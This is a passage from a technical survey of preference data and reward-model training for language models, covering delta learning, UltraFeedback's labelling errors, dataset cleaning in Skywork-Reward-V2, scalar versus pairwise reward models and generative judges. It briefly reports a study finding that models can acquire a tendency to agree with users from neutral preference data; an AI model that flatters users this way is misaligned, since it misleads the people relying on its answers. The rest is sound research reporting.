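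They demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings on average. When they trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1.

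The main experiment used the prompts from Tulu 3's preference data to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model the Tulu 3 team had started from.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tulu 3's judged pairs | 63.0 |

The best dataset built without a judge's ratings matched Tulu 3's, for which the GPT-4o ratings alone cost about $10,000. GPT-4o chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's did not raise the average score.

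Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate a sample of responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse, those in which the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were chosen over the 32- and 14-billion models' responses. Even the rejected responses in those pairs were much better than the trained model's own, so training may have pushed it away from good behaviour.

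A pair with a wide score gap is also no use if the model has already learned the difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, criticise selection by score gap for this reason. They instead estimate how strongly each pair would change the current model, and report that this cut computation to a third without hurting results. The Bradley–Terry loss supports their argument, because its slope is close to zero for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

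### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 team used delta learning for its reasoning models because UltraFeedback's method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning. The team had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected ones for 200,000 prompts. It filtered only the chosen responses because it thought a mistake in a rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

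Further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses had made the Olmo model worse. Using the same kind of responses as the better half of a pair improved it on most tests, according to *Olmo 3*. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model before and after DPO:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 |
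| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 |

Scores fell on both tests of precise instruction-following, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning later more than made up for the loss. For its non-reasoning models, where a varied pool was available, the team added judged pairs to the delta-learning pairs and found that using both kinds worked better than using either alone.

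The results of Curci and colleagues, described earlier, are much less favourable. They trained six models on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Three got worse, and the others either stayed the same or improved far less than they did with judged data. They also tried Olmo 3's pairing of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, with reasoning switched off, but the average result over all their pairings was still well below that from judged data. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because two of their six models had about 7 billion parameters, close to the size of those Geng and colleagues trained.

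In the heading experiment, DPO exaggerated the one difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that it would also exaggerate a difference nobody intended. Geng and colleagues allow for random errors in the labels, which tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a fixed difference in style between two models would not. Training may also pass on habits that affect the substance of responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whose experiments include delta-learning pairs, reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from neutral data.

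All these experiments trained policies directly. The risk is probably greater for a separate preference model, because it could order every training pair correctly by recognising which model wrote each response. It would then be of little use for ranking 16 responses from a single policy.

### Errors in UltraFeedback

Datasets rated by a language model also contain errors, and UltraFeedback's are the best documented because so many people have used it. In late 2023 Argilla, a company that made data-labelling tools, noticed that GPT-4 had harshly criticised some responses that had the maximum overall score of 10. The dataset had 2,628 responses with that score, and many should have had a 1. A rule that picks the response with the highest overall score would choose these wrongly scored responses.

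The UltraFeedback team released corrected scores that December. It changed the 10 to a 1 where the response's aspect ratings averaged 2 or less, kept the 10 where the average was above 4, and had the remaining responses rescored. Argilla published its own version, which ignored the overall score and chose responses by their average aspect rating. If the faulty scores were still in the data when Cui and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating, those scores may explain part of the advantage of aspect ratings.

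The aspect ratings also contain mistakes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a prompt where the task is to give only the name of the singer of "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*. The correct answer is LaVern Baker.

| Response | UltraFeedback score | Similarity to a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Cher", then an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| "Mr. Featherstone", then more unrelated questions | 3.00 | 0.08 |
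| "LaVern Baker" | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| "Adam Sandler", with 70% confidence | 2.50 | 0.11 |

In this example, pairing the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one would train the model to prefer "Cher" over "Adam Sandler". Pairing the highest-rated response with a random one would mark the correct answer as rejected one time in three.

Lee and colleagues found the example by looking for prompts where the two columns disagree. To test whether such labels do harm, they trained models on the 1% of prompts with the worst agreement, first with the original labels and then with labels based on the reference answers. Relabelling raised the win rate on one benchmark from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO. Checking for disagreement is a good way to find prompts worth reading, but these results don't justify relabelling them automatically.

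UltraFeedback's other problem is contamination, or overlap between training data and a test. Its prompts include the TruthfulQA questions, so a policy trained on UltraFeedback has learned from judged answers to that test, and its score may overstate how truthful it is. Argilla removed these prompts in a later version, and Haldar and colleagues left them out of their dataset for the same reason. Searching for shared text finds most such overlaps. The Olmo 3 team, for example, looked for training examples that contained at least half of a test question's short word sequences, ignoring generic phrases.

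### Ties caused by rounding

Haldar and colleagues had a reward model score five responses to each of 3,854 prompts. For 444 prompts, or 11.5%, at least two responses had the same score. The cause was bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, where many of the scores fell, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so 18.27 and 18.30 both become 18.25.

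When responses have tied scores, a sorting program still puts one of them first, often the one listed first. If the list always has the models in the same order, the same model wins every tie. Computing the final score in a more precise format should prevent most of these ties.

The researchers dropped every prompt with a tie or with two neighbouring scores less than 0.5 apart, which left 2,279 prompts, 59% of the total. One close pair among five responses was enough to remove the whole prompt. Someone who needs only pairs could drop just the close ones.

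### How Skywork-Reward-V2 cleaned 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest cleaning effort so far in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Human annotators checked a small share of them under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to the tested ones: eight for each pair the reward model got wrong, four for each pair where it gave the correct choice a probability of 0.6, and one where that probability was 0.9. Several language models labelled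 the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

The second stage had no human annotators. The researchers trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs. They used it, along with the best model from the first stage and the language-model judges, to test the existing labels, and kept the pairs whose labels passed.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model is the scalar model that led *RewardBench 2*. It averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels must therefore have been wrong.

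In a test on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve the starting model. About 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model.

Another test, limited to the first round, compared ways of cleaning. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. A further experiment suggests that the annotators' tools mattered more than the fact that they were human:

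| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full rules | 74.2 |

The three groups contained different pairs, and models trained on them before cleaning already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points from unaided human judgement could therefore be chance, though the gain of 3.2 from the full procedure is unlikely to be. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a language model with the same tools would do as well as the annotators.

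Filtering with reward models also misses mistakes that the filter shares with the labels. These mistakes can spread to other datasets, since both Pukdee and colleagues and Haldar and colleagues used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to judge their own data.

### Warning signs in a dataset

A dataset is suspect if its labels are easy to predict without reading the responses. The quickest check is to count how often the chosen response is the longer one. This was true of 55% of pairs in the judged data that Curci and colleagues used, 82% of pairs that chose Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, and 87% of pairs that chose Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

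A dataset can pass this check and still be bad. In pairs from two OLMo 2 models, the chosen response was longer only 48% of the time, but training on them gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features of each response, such as bold text, but nothing about its content or length. They measured how often it would rate a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, where guessing would score 50%. On mathematics problems it reached 83% for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair of models. A builder should run this test separately for each type of prompt.

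The same check is worth running on the name of the model that wrote each response. In the data of Haldar and colleagues, the smallest model's answer came last for 80% of prompts. A preference model could therefore get many pairs right by learning to recognise that model's style, even if the low rankings fairly reflect a weak model.

Unusually high training accuracy is a reason to check whether a model has learned a shortcut. Models trained on pairs from only two generators ordered their training pairs about 27% more accurately than models trained on judged data from many generators, but did worse on benchmarks.

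The scores also need checking. Many identical scores suggest rounding, and an unexpected cluster at the top of the scale may come from a recording error like UltraFeedback's. Argilla found that error by sorting the responses by score and reading the critiques of the highest-rated ones, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a model.

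## Training a model that scores responses separately or compares them together

The same preference pairs can train either a scalar reward model or a pairwise comparator. Comparators need more compute to rank many candidates, but they can use small differences between two responses that a model scoring each one separately may miss. The evidence for this advantage on text is weaker than one might expect, because few experiments change only whether the model processes the responses together.

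### Building a scalar reward model

Developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. As it processes a text, the model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers usually replace this last layer with one that outputs a single number, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The new layer multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion weights, the list has 3,072 numbers, so the new layer needs only about 3,000 weights.

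In each training step, the network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and only the Bradley–Terry loss combines the two scores. Training updates the whole language model, not just the new layer, to reduce that loss.

The loss depends on the type of label. When the labels say only whether a response is correct, developers use a cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the right label. When the labels are ratings, they can minimise the squared difference between score and rating. For UltraFeedback's reward model, Cui and colleagues formed pairs from GPT-4's ratings and added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the scores further apart when the ratings are further apart.

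### Starting model and data

Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar models with the Bradley–Terry loss to find out which choices matter. They varied the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. One dataset was Tulu 3's, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The other had 80,000 pairs that the Skywork team had selected from existing datasets. These are the best average scores on RewardBench 2 for each combination:

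| Starting model | Tulu 3 pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after imitation training | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after imitation training | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

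Small gaps in this table mean little, because each figure is the best of several runs. Elsewhere in the paper, two runs with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another two scored 72.9 and 71.9, so a difference of about one point can be due to chance.

The choice of starting model affected the score more than model size did. On the combined data, a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, slightly above one built from Tulu 3 70B after imitation training. One built from the raw Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, scored 64.9. The 7.9-point gain from using the Instruct version was about twice the gain from moving to a model nine times as large within the same family.

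The reward models kept strengths and weaknesses of the models they were trained from. Those built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at mathematics, reached 71.6% on the mathematics questions, ahead of both 70-billion-parameter models. In the Tulu 3 series, starting from the DPO version instead of the imitation-trained one raised accuracy on mathematics from 57.9% to 62.8% but lowered it on safety from 89.8% to 86.0%. DPO had changed the policy itself in much the same way.

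The Skywork data gave higher average scores than the Tulu 3 data for all five smaller starting models, despite having less than a third as many pairs. But the better dataset depended on the skill being tested. When the starting model was the imitation-trained Tulu 3 8B, the Tulu 3 pairs gave 74.3% on factual accuracy, compared with 62.9% for the Skywork pairs. The Skywork pairs gave 93.7% on recognising off-topic answers, compared with 71.3% for the Tulu 3 pairs. Training on both datasets kept most of each advantage, with 73.3% on factual accuracy and 88.9% on recognising off-topic answers.

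Combining the datasets raised Qwen's score from 64.5 to 73.3, but more than half of the gain came from a single domain, which tests whether a model gives equally correct answers similar scores. The score in that domain rose from 56.0 to 87.6, while accuracy on safety and off-topic answers fell. A developer who only needs to find the best of several candidates would gain less than the average suggests.

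A reward model for reinforcement learning also has to suit the policy it trains. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the imitation-trained Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. One reward model, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the policy's average only to 54.5. Another, built from the policy's own starting model, scored just 55.6 on the benchmark but raised the average to 60.7. The team therefore advises developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

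### How many passes through the data

Developers long trained reward models for a single epoch because they feared the overfitting that InstructGPT's team had seen. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch sometimes helps, depending on the learning rate.

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 pairs | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
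| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 pairs | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu 3 pairs | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork pairs | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu 3 pairs | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the model worse, a sign of overfitting. At the two lower rates, a second epoch added about three points for Tulu 3 8B on its own data. The gains in the last two rows are no larger than the difference between repeated runs. A third epoch never clearly helped, so two epochs at a low learning rate is a reasonable default, or one to save compute.

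Training on pairs can also damage abilities that the starting model already had. *PaTaRM* trained scalar models from Qwen3 and compared them with the original Qwen3 models, prompted to judge responses. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 78.1 to 86.3. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses, its overall score fell slightly, from 71.0 to 70.3. Its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.6% on easy pairs but fell from 62.8% to 56.2% on hard ones, where the worse response has the more polished style. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. *PaTaRM* attributes such results to overfitting, and the split between easy and hard pairs suggests that the scalar models had learned to rely on style.

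### PairRanker step by step

In designing PairRanker, Jiang and colleagues argued that separate scores work well when one answer is obviously better, but that capable models often produce answers that differ by only a few words, and that even people struggle to judge such answers without comparing them. PairRanker handles a pair as follows:

1. It joins the prompt, the first candidate and the second candidate into a single input, with a special marker at the start of each part.
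2. DeBERTa, a network with about 400 million parameters, processes the whole input. Every word can affect the representation of every other word, so what the network computes for one candidate depends on the other.
3. The network's outputs at the three markers serve as summaries of the prompt and the two candidates.
4. A small additional network takes the prompt's summary together with the first candidate's and outputs a score. It then does the same for the second candidate.
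5. The difference between the two scores is the verdict. If it is positive, the first candidate is better.

PairRanker's scores depend on both responses in the pair. A response might score 1.2 against one alternative and −0.3 against another, whereas a scalar model gives it the same score in every comparison. PairRanker can therefore represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

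Its loss differs from Bradley–Terry's too. Jiang and colleagues treat each score as the answer to a yes-or-no question, whether this candidate is the better of the two, and use cross-entropy:

loss = −log σ(score of the better) − log(1 − σ(score of the worse))

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The formula printed in the paper contains only the first term. On its own, that term would let a model reach a low loss by giving every candidate a high score, so a working version needs the second term as well.

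If the better candidate scores 1.5 and the worse one −0.5, this loss is 0.68. If the scores are 5.5 and 3.5, the gap is the same but the loss is 3.53, because the worse candidate has a high score. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13 in both cases because it depends only on the gap. PairRanker's scores therefore have a natural zero point, and a score above it means that the candidate is more likely than not to win this comparison.

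For training, Jiang and colleagues added the reference answer to the 11 candidates for each prompt. Using every pair would have been slow, so they drew pairs at random and found that five per prompt were enough for good results. With 100,000 training prompts, that makes about half a million pairs.

The order of the candidates can change the result, because the network also takes in the position of each word. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order within each training pair so that PairRanker would learn to give the same answer either way, but shuffling doesn't guarantee this. When they used the finished model, they ran each pair in both orders, which takes 110 runs for 11 candidates.

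### How well PairRanker matched ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues compared PairRanker with two earlier systems that score candidates separately. SimCLS measures the similarity between a network's representations of the prompt and the response. SummaReranker processes the prompt and one response together and learns to tell the best candidate from the rest. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's ranking and ChatGPT's, where 100 would be perfect agreement, and the average rank ChatGPT gave each method's top choice among the 11 candidates.

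| Method | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking | ChatGPT's average rank for the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00 | 6.14 |
| BARTScore, using the reference answer | 38.49 | 3.69 |
| SimCLS | 39.89 | 3.50 |
| SummaReranker | 41.13 | 3.66 |
| PairRanker | 46.98 | 3.20 |

PairRanker agreed with ChatGPT more closely than its BARTScore training labels did, even though it had no reference answer when it ranked the candidates. The errors in the labels were probably irregular enough that training averaged many of them out. The two systems that score candidates separately also agreed with ChatGPT slightly more closely than BARTScore did.

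The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of reading two responses together, because SimCLS and SummaReranker differ from PairRanker in their losses as well as their inputs. Neither is a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and some of PairRanker's lead could come from how it was trained. PairRanker also didn't lead on every measure. SummaReranker's choices tied with or beat the answers of Vicuna, one of the best models in the pool, on 55.6% of prompts, compared with 54.8% for PairRanker's choices.

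Jiang and colleagues used ChatGPT's rankings as the standard of comparison because they could not afford a large human evaluation. The correlation of 46.98 therefore measures agreement with ChatGPT rather than with people.

### PairRM

PairRM, PairRanker's successor, has the same design and size. According to LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, its developers trained it on six datasets of human preferences, so unlike PairRanker, it doesn't depend on similarity to a reference answer. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, but on one set of human comparisons it scored within a point of a 13-billion-parameter scalar model trained on UltraFeedback.

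The other change is that PairRM accepts longer text. PairRanker allowed 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the prompt and 128 for each of the two candidates, 384 in all. PairRM allows 1,224 for the prompt and 412 for each candidate, 2,048 in all. But 412 tokens is only about 300 words of English, and many current models write much longer answers. A comparator that doesn't process the end of a response can't detect a wrong conclusion there.

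Developers can get around this limit by building a comparator from a larger language model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes a version for summaries in which the model receives a prompt with a text and two summaries and is instructed to output 1 or 2. Training then uses the model's output for a chosen token as the preference score. But most large language models process text strictly from left to right, so they form their representation of the first summary before reaching the second. This adds another asymmetry between the two positions, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that verdicts still depend heavily on order even after shuffling.

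### Does reading two responses together help?

The cleanest comparison of the two designs comes from work on images. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a study of generated driving scenes, trained a scalar scorer and a comparator to judge which of two pictures of a vehicle looked better. Both were built on the same frozen image network, and the comparator was designed so that swapping the pictures always flips the sign of its output. On the test set, the comparator was right 95% of the time and the scalar scorer 91%.

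That cuts the errors from 9% to 5%. But the scalar model may have had an unnecessary handicap. Its scores were limited to between 0 and 1, and the study put their difference directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference could be at most 1, so the model could never predict a probability above 0.73, even for obvious pairs. Training therefore kept adjusting the model on easy pairs it already ranked correctly.

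For text, the strongest evidence comes from judges that researchers prompted but did not train. In *MENLO*, seeing both responses raised a judge's accuracy at identifying the better one by up to 18 percentage points. Judges that saw one response at a time were still 15.1 points less accurate on average when their prompts included worked examples. A trained scalar model has less to gain from seeing both responses, because training on many thousands of pairs has already taught it a consistent scale, which a prompted judge lacks.

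A comparator can also lose some of its advantage if its verdicts are inconsistent. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns generated images and video, found that smaller models in particular often changed their verdict when the two candidates swapped places. When this happens, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the model's accuracy on that pair is 50%, the same as guessing. The paper trains its model on pairs but has it score candidates one at a time.

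### The general preference model

A scalar model can't represent a cycle, and a comparator has to process every pair to find one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model that can represent cycles while processing each response only once. The model outputs several numbers for each response instead of a single score, and a fixed formula compares the numbers of any two responses.

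In the simplest version, each response gets two numbers, a and b, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The preference score for A over B is

s(A over B) = aA × bB − bA × aB

and the logistic function turns it into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping A and B flips the sign, so the order of the responses can never affect the verdict. On the circle, the score is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. Each response therefore beats everything up to half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything up to half a turn behind.

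Now place three responses at equal distances around the circle.

| Response | Angle | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| B | 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The score for A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which gives a probability of 0.70. The scores for B over C and for C over A are also 0.87. This reproduces the 70% cycle described earlier, which a Bradley–Terry model can't fit. The formula can also produce an ordinary ranking. If A, B and C are at 0°, 30° and 60°, A beats B with probability 0.62, B beats C with probability 0.62, and A beats C with probability 0.70.

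If b is the same constant for every response and a can take any value, the formula becomes a constant times aA − aB, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The versions in the experiments use up to eight numbers per response, grouped in twos. The network also computes a weight for each group from the prompt alone, and the final score is the weighted sum:

s(A over B) = Σ λ × (aA × bB − bA × aB)

The groups might correspond to different qualities, such as helpfulness or style, and the weights λ to how much each quality matters for the prompt. With enough numbers per response, the formula can reproduce any set of pairwise preference scores.

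The model needs the same number of readings as a scalar model, and comparing the results takes only a little arithmetic. Like a comparator, it can represent cyclic preferences, but because it reads each response alone, it cannot check one directly against another.

### Results of the general preference model

The cyclic preferences in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* came from four datasets built from UltraFeedback. In one of them, honesty ranks above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty. The general preference model got 100% of the comparisons right on all four. The Bradley–Terry model got 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others.

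It would be fairer to compare the Bradley–Terry results with the best score any ranking could get than with random guessing, the paper's baseline. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 67%, and three of the four Bradley–Terry models came close to that. The test used new comparisons drawn from the training dataset, so the perfect scores show that the model can store cycles but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

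On RewardBench, with ordinary preferences, the gain depended on the size of the starting model:

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | General, 2 numbers | General, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.85 | 80.33 | 82.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.90 |

The ability to represent cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, because RewardBench mostly has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, and a single score can always put two responses in order. The general model may learn more from contradictory training pairs, or it may benefit from design details such as its prompt-dependent weights. Most of the benefit disappeared with the larger starting model, where the general model also did slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model on safety and reasoning.

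The researchers also used both kinds of model to train policies and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The general model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but it also led to longer answers, which AlpacaEval's automatic judge tends to favour. In 10 of the 12, the general model led to a lower length-corrected win rate. In one case, the plain win rate rose from 42.1% to 45.6% while the corrected one fell from 40.0% to 36.1%, and the average answer grew by 17%.

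Work on the idea has continued. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the model to reinforcement learning, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* separates the part of a preference that fits a ranking from the part that forms cycles. The case for this approach remains modest for anyone who wants a single ranking of candidates, because its clearest advantage is representing preferences that no ranking can satisfy.

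### When to train on differences between ratings

Many datasets contain ratings, as UltraFeedback does, and their builders turn the ratings into pairs by choice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when this helps. They compare two losses for a model that reads responses one at a time, so their results concern how to train a scalar model and say nothing about reading two responses together. A pointwise loss asks the model to reproduce each rating:

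(score − rating)²

A pairwise loss asks it to reproduce the difference between two ratings for the same prompt:

((score A − score B) − (rating A − rating B))²

Suppose a judge rates two answers to an easy question 4.5 and 4.0, and two answers to a hard question 2.5 and 2.0. To fit the ratings, the model has to learn that answers to the easy question get two more points than answers to the hard one. That difference doesn't help it rank answers to the same question. It also doesn't affect the pairwise loss, which subtracts one answer's rating from the other's for the same question, so the two points cancel.

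The difference between prompts does harm only if the model can't represent it properly. In that case, a model trained on ratings distorts its scores within each prompt to fit the differences between prompts, and more data doesn't remove the error. For a finite set of possible scoring functions, Lee and colleagues prove the following limits on the error in comparing responses to the same prompt, leaving out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of functions:

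- pointwise: 2ε + (F² + F × R)/P + V/N
- pairwise: F²/P + (V + F × R)/N

P is the number of prompts and N is the total number of ratings. F is the largest score the functions can give, R is the largest rating, and V is the variance of the noise in the ratings. ε is the error of the best available function, and it appears only in the pointwise limit. The pairwise loss also makes better use of several responses per prompt. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, its limit divides the F × R term by 40,000 instead of 10,000.

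Subtracting ratings also discards information. Suppose one response in 100 cites a source, and the judge rewards citations. If citations occur at random, only about 2% of the pairs for a given prompt contain one response with a citation and one without. A model trained with the pairwise loss can learn about citations only from those pairs, while a model trained with a pointwise loss can also learn by comparing answers with citations to one prompt and answers without them to another. Lee and colleagues show that either loss can be better for linear models, which add up weighted features of a response. The pairwise loss removes the bias from differences between prompts but can make the estimates noisier.

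A simulation matched the theory. When ratings had no offset between prompts, models trained with the pointwise loss chose better actions than those trained with the pairwise loss in every run where the data included some informative comparisons. As the researchers increased the offset, the models trained with the pairwise loss began to choose better actions.

The researchers then tested real responses, using 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings. The researchers trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and used the other 200 to measure regret, the reward lost by picking a response other than the best. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, the pairwise loss led to clearly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it cut regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

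Few preference datasets have close to 64 rated responses per prompt, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain on ordinary datasets. The scorers also worked from fixed representations, while developers normally train the whole language model. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on differences still makes sense when ratings vary a lot from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the response. Builders don't need to form pairs, since subtracting each prompt's average error before squaring gives the same squared loss up to a constant.

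### Choosing between the designs

The number of candidates matters most, because a comparator's computation grows much faster with it than a scalar model's. Counting readings can be misleading, though, because comparators can be small. As a rough illustration, the last column compares the computation of a comparator of PairRM's size, run in both orders, with that of a scalar model of 8 billion parameters. It assumes a prompt of 200 tokens, responses of 400 tokens each, and computation proportional to the tokens processed times the model's parameters.

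| Candidates | Scalar readings | Comparator readings, both orders | Comparator's computation relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 times |
| 16 | 16 | 240 | 1.25 times |
| 64 | 64 | 4,032 | 5.25 times |

The small comparator needs much less computation than the scorer for four candidates and about the same amount for 16. If both models had 8 billion parameters, the comparator would need 25 times as much computation for 16 candidates. It would then have to be considerably more accurate to justify its use, and none of the results above show such a gap between trained models of equal size on text.

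The choice also depends on how close the candidates are in quality. When one response is plainly better, both designs will usually pick it. A comparator is more likely to be worth the extra computation when the candidates are all good and differ only in details, as they often do when a single strong policy writes them all. Jiang and colleagues tested candidates from a single model in summarisation, translation and a constrained writing task, and PairRanker beat the methods that score candidates separately.

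Scalar models also suit reinforcement learning better because the training algorithm needs a reward for each response. According to *PaTaRM*, converting comparisons into separate rewards introduces errors and makes training less stable. The computation needed to compare pairs also recurs at every training step.

A developer who only needs to pick a good answer can combine the designs. A scalar model can score 16 candidates and pass the best four to a comparator, which then needs 12 readings instead of 240. The comparator is used where the candidates are closest, but it can't recover a good response that the scalar model has discarded.

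## Training a judge that reasons in writing before it chooses

A generative reward model, unlike a scalar model or a comparator, has to learn to write out its reasoning as well as reach a verdict. Preference datasets record which response won but rarely why, so developers usually let the model write its own reasoning and reward the model when its verdict matches the label.

### How the reward works

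Most of these judges train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Training on one preference pair takes four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and both responses and writes several separate judgements, often eight, each ending in a verdict.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
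3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes judgements with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct verdict then gets a normalized score of 0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

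Training rewards the whole judgement based on its verdict, so it reinforces muddled reasoning that reaches the correct verdict by luck as strongly as careful reasoning that reaches the same verdict.

The third step also cancels some changes developers make to the reward. Doubling the reward for correct verdicts changes nothing, and neither does giving −1 instead of 0 for wrong ones. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that they had made such a change in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders doubled every correct reward in a group, so it had almost no effect.

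### J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 pairs that no person had labelled. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected response to the original prompt. The other 5,000 prompts were mathematics problems, where the rejected response reached a wrong answer.

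J1 trained on both orders of each pair in the same batch. The main version received a reward for every correct verdict. Another version received a reward only when it judged both orders correctly, which reduced position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its position in the input.

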